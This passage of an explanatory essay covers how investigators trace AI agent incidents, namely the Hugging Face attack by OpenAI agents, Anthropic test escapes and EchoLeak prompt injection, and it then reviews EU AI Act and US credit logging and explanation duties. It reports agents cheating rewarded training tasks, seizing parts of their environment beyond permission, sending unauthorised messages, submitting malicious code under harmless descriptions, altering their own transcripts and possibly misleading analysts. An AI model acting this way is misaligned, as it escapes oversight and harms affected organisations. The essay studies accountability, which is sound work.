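The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. These analyst agents searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, rated what they found and wrote over a thousand pages about it. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack comes from one of these searches. The investigators read many messages and some transcript excerpts themselves, but admit that they often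 had to rely on the analyst agents' conclusions.

The analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed all the altered transcripts. These mistakes are unsurprising, given that GPT-5.6 Sol often named the wrong step in Zheng and colleagues' tests, which used far shorter transcripts.

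GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

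A worse possibility is that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misled Wijk and colleagues, since some of the attackers were instances of the same model. The researchers noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have. Ordinary mistakes and overly charitable readings of the agents' behaviour seem more likely, because the researchers found examples of both. These problems particularly weaken the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, since it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol recognising deception. The matches between messages and actions are easier to trust, because anyone with the transcripts can check whether a particular action produced a particular message.

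Using a different model might have been difficult. The Record reports that safety filters blocked Hugging Face's security team from analysing the attack with frontier models, so the team used an open-weight model on its own machines. The METR and Redwood researchers ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol with the filters removed. Investigators without the developer's help may have to use a weaker model.

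### What OpenAI says about training

The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's report does, but Wijk and colleagues did not check its claims about this. OpenAI reviewed millions of past rollouts, including the models' written reasoning, and found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the set-up to access and copy the original, and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time of a social media post, although its interface had no way to do this. It took control of parts of its environment that it was not meant to touch, changed the time and was also rewarded.

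OpenAI also measured how often such behaviour occurred during training runs that contributed to the internal model. Cheating and unauthorised probing of the environment became more common. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data not meant for other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the messages arose from training with an official tool that lets agents work together.

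This evidence has the same gap as OpenAI's explanation of the goblins. The behaviour became more common, as it should if training rewarded it, but the model was also becoming more capable, and a more capable model may find more ways to cheat even without such rewards. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by repeating the training without the rewards for cheating, but it reports no such experiment. Nautiyal's results with a single planted word suggest that it would also be hard to identify the rollouts responsible using influence methods. The explanation involving the collaboration tool is more speculative. If rewards were strengthening a habit that came from the tool, the overall rate of unauthorised messages should probably have risen too.

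### What the investigation left out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions. They excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and asked why the investigation didn't cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

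The facts in OpenAI's report support that objection. Agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since May. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems by using material that earlier agents had left behind. A study of one week in July can't show what these events have in common.

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for fuller investigations. The table compares the access METR asked for, as The Decoder describes it, with what the investigators had.

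| Access that METR proposed | Access in the OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searching training data for similar incidents | None |
| Removing parts of the training data to measure their effect | None |

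An outsider would need the last two kinds of access to check OpenAI's account of the training. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free computing. But they acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

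Anthropic had a different tracing problem because it began without a known incident. On 23 July, it started searching the transcripts of its past cyber evaluations for cases where Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that the review covered more than 141,000 evaluation runs. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything, so the incidents might never have been discovered without the stored transcripts. According to The Record, Anthropic said in July that METR would review the incidents with access to all the transcripts. This would avoid the problem METR had with its first set of transcripts from OpenAI, which contained less than a third of the relevant activity.

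## What European law requires to be recorded and explained

Anthropic could search for past incidents because it had kept its test transcripts. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make some record-keeping compulsory for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Credit scoring of individuals is one of them, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes, so the Act covers the bank's three agents. In July 2026, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed most of these duties.

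### Who has the duties

The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that built the loan pipeline itself is both. If it bought the pipeline from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under Article 25, the bank becomes the provider if it puts its name on the system, modifies it substantially or turns a general-purpose system into one that scores applicants. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the 2026 changes.

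The company that supplies the language model inside the pipeline may be neither the provider nor the deployer. It must agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. If somebody turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original developer must hand over documentation, describe known faults and allow testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The amendments added fines for breaking these duties. Information disclosed under them could show that a supplier knew its document reader mishandled fortnightly pay. But the supplier has to give only what the provider needs for compliance, which may be less than an investigator needs to trace one refusal.

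### When the duties begin

The dates below apply to credit scoring and other uses that the Act lists in Annex III. The duties that begin in December 2027 for those uses begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Duty | Applies from | Tracing question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) and keeping them (Articles 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | Which inputs, which agent |
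| Data governance (Article 10) | 2 December 2027 | Which training data |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | 2 December 2027 | Which training data, and how the developers meant the system to work |
| Cooperation between suppliers (Article 25) | 2 December 2027 | Which training data, and which component has known faults |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026, on paper | Any of the four, depending on the investigation |
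| Explanation for the person affected (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, on paper | Which inputs |
| Public summary of training data (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | Which training data |

It is unclear when Articles 73 and 86 take effect. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Both articles are in Chapter IX, so they still apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed.

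Article 111 also exempts operators of systems already in use when the Chapter III duties begin from the Act, unless they significantly change the system's design afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Loan applicants probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027, though a court could decide otherwise. A bank that launched its pipeline in November 2027 and never significantly changed the design could avoid the duties. Few banks will manage this for long, because replacing the language model would probably count as a significant change.

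### What a log could leave out

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to noticing risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its release, or monitoring by the deployer. The article does not list explaining individual decisions as a purpose. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match.

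The AI Act doesn't list what a log of a loan decision must contain, so a bank might claim that times and file names are enough. A regulator could object that Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that nobody could notice a risk from so little information. The text doesn't settle the argument, but a log with only times and file names would omit most of what an investigator needs.

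| Missing from the log | What the investigator can't establish |
|---|---|
| The input each agent received | Whether agent 3 had the payslip and could have noticed the mistake |
| Messages between agents | Whether agent 1 wrote "monthly" or agent 2 added it |
| Model and prompt versions | Whether a rerun tests the system that refused the loan or a later one |
| The agent behind each entry | Which agent acted, if all three share one account |

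*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a fuller list of possible causes of an incident: flaws in how developers built or trained the system, conditions of the particular task, and "cognitive errors", which are failures to notice, understand, decide or act. The term doesn't imply a human-like mind. Agent 1, for example, may have missed the pay period on the payslip, or read it and still treated the amount as monthly. Its written reasoning might show which happened, and the two faults could need different repairs.

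They ask developers to keep three kinds of information:

- Activity logs: every input and output of the model and of the software around it, including instructions, retrieved text and written reasoning, with times and identifiers.
- System information: the exact version, settings such as the random seed, and a record of what changed between versions. For serious incidents, investigators may also need access to the same version of the model.
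- Tool information: what each tool could do, what the agent asked it to do, what it returned, and its state before and after.

The third kind can contain causes that the first does not. For example, if an agent uses a web browser, its log may show every page it saw but not a setting the user accepted in an earlier session.

One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public notices describe what happened but not why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious in its reasoning and followed them anyway. Without the logs and written reasoning, outsiders can't tell which happened or judge whether Microsoft's repair dealt with the cause.

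A full log is useful only if it is accurate, but Article 12 doesn't explicitly require the provider to stop a system from altering its own log. Some agents altered their transcripts in the Hugging Face incident.

### Standards for logs and agent traces

The Act leaves much of the detail to European standards. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. For logs, the main candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. It was still a draft in 2025, and the European standards bodies planned to adopt it. The standards for high-risk systems are late, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the delay as one reason for postponing the duties.

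Software developers have meanwhile been working on their own common formats. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what programs do, has conventions for AI agents that give standard names to facts such as the agent's identity, the model it used and the tools it called. Each operation carries its own number and the number of the operation that started it, so an investigator can reconstruct which agent called which.

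In 2025 these conventions were still provisional. They advised developers not to record the text of prompts and answers by default, because the text may be sensitive. A bank that kept the default settings would therefore have no record of the word "monthly".

### How long to keep the logs, and who may see them

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer. Technical documentation must remain available for ten years after the system's release. An authority could therefore still read how a pipeline was supposed to work long after the bank had deleted the logs showing how the pipeline handled a particular applicant.

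Six months is short for a dispute. The German court that ordered SCHUFA to explain a score in November 2025 was considering a loan refused in 2018. The words "under their control" also leave a gap if the model runs on another company's servers. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period if somebody needs to investigate, and making it longer from the start where agents help with financial decisions.

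Companies object to the cost of such records. For a loan pipeline, storage should be a small part of that cost. If the three agents read and write 30,000 tokens per application, or about 120 kilobytes of text, a million applications would take up 120 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Designing the log, securing it and proving that it complies probably cost far more, especially while the standards are unfinished. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 in a plan to simplify digital rules, and Euronews (2025) named systems that assess loan applications among those affected. The delay gives companies time to build logging properly, but applicants refused before December 2027 can't rely on the Act to ensure that the evidence is kept.

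Privacy is a better argument for keeping less data. A useful log of the loan pipeline contains the applicant's payslip and possibly details of her family or health. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted extracts in incident reports and giving the full logs only to investigators. A company could also store coded fingerprints instead of text, as Nautiyal did for his rollouts, but then an investigator can't read the agent's input. Restricting access and deleting the text after a fixed period seems a better compromise, provided the company stops the deletion if someone complains.

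The Act gives authorities, but not the public, access to logs and documents. A provider must hand over its logs if an authority makes a reasoned request. The authority must protect trade secrets, ask only for data it strictly needs and delete that data afterwards. Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through that authority and, if these are not enough, ask it to organise tests of the system. The applicant has no right under the Act to see the log, although the GDPR gives her access to her own personal data.

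How useful private logs are depends on who is looking for the fault and why. Private records can reveal problems, as Anthropic's did. But Ezell and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive to publish unflattering findings and may not use the best methods of analysis. An authority's right of access helps only if the authority has enough staff to use it and some reason to ask. The Future of Privacy Forum found in summer 2026 that several member states had not yet appointed authorities for some AI systems.

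### Records of the training data

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that represent the people the system will assess and meet other quality criteria, and to examine the data for bias. A provider that did this for agent 1 should have noticed that almost all the payslips in its data covered a full month. The duty is better at preventing such errors than at tracing them, because a description of a dataset can't prove that the dataset caused a particular refusal. It is unclear how a provider could examine the data that another company used to pretrain a language model.

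Looking for ethnic bias requires data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR normally protects. A new Article 4a, in force since July 2026, lets providers and deployers process such data if they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. They may not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions protect the applicants but make it harder for an outside investigator to repeat the comparison.

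The technical documentation required by Article 11 covers the design of the whole system and must be ready before the system is released. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover below a limit may use a simplified form. None of these duties requires anyone to trace how a model computed a particular result. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such ability can apparently omit the description.

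Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Their providers must publish a summary of the training data. They fill in the Commission's template by naming large public datasets and listing the web domains from which they took the most text. A summary might therefore name a consumer-advice website, but not the refusal letters on it. Formal enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

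### Serious incidents and models used inside a company

Providers must report serious incidents, which the Act defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A pipeline that unlawfully discriminated against an ethnic group could qualify, though a single misread payslip probably doesn't.

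The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete, which is sensible because tracing can take a long time. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the most useful rule in the Act for counterfactual tests, because rerunning a repaired pipeline can't show why the old one failed. But the rule doesn't require the provider to preserve the old version once the authorities know about the change.

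Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the Commission published a form for this in November 2025. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. Under one of its recitals, the duties for general-purpose models also should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could therefore keep its most capable model for its own researchers and argue that the reporting duty doesn't apply.

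Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The text of the Act makes this a realistic concern. Some of the attacking agents ran on a publicly available model and the rest on an unreleased one, and the public model provides a firmer basis for a duty to report. If all of the agents had run on the unreleased model, OpenAI could have described the whole event as testing.

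The exclusion is narrower than "internal use". Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a company that screens its own job applicants with an unreleased system is not exempt. The exclusion also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and agents that attack another company have arguably gone beyond testing anyway. However, "tests in real-world conditions" refers to planned trials, so it is uncertain whether an accidental escape would count as one.

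### The applicant's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank. These must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

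The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. If the three agents refuse the loan by themselves, the applicant would normally rely on the GDPR, as the woman refused a phone contract did. Article 86 matters more if a bank employee reads the score, considers the file and makes the decision, because the GDPR right covers automated decisions. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the new right to have limited practical effect because the GDPR right already exists. That seems right for most credit refusals, since the SCHUFA ruling already extends the GDPR right to scores that lenders rely on heavily.

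BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, wants a broad reading of the right to explanation. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says the explanation should include the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. In the loan case, this would let the applicant see the wrong income figure. BEUC also wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain one.

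BEUC also hopes that explanations will help people recognise biased data or poor human oversight, so that they can complain to an authority. This asks too much of explanations, because a letter about one decision may show the applicant that nobody checked her file, but it can't reveal bias.

### The American rule for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, already require a lender to give the specific main reasons for refusing credit, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so there is no dispute about which systems count as high-risk.

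The reasons can still be uninformative. The official sample form includes "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which is almost what agent 3 wrote, and the lender need not state the income figure it used. The American rule on records is more helpful for tracing. For consumer credit, the lender must generally keep the application, and any recorded information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision. Those records would probably include the figure that agent 1 passed to agent 2, with the word "monthly" attached.
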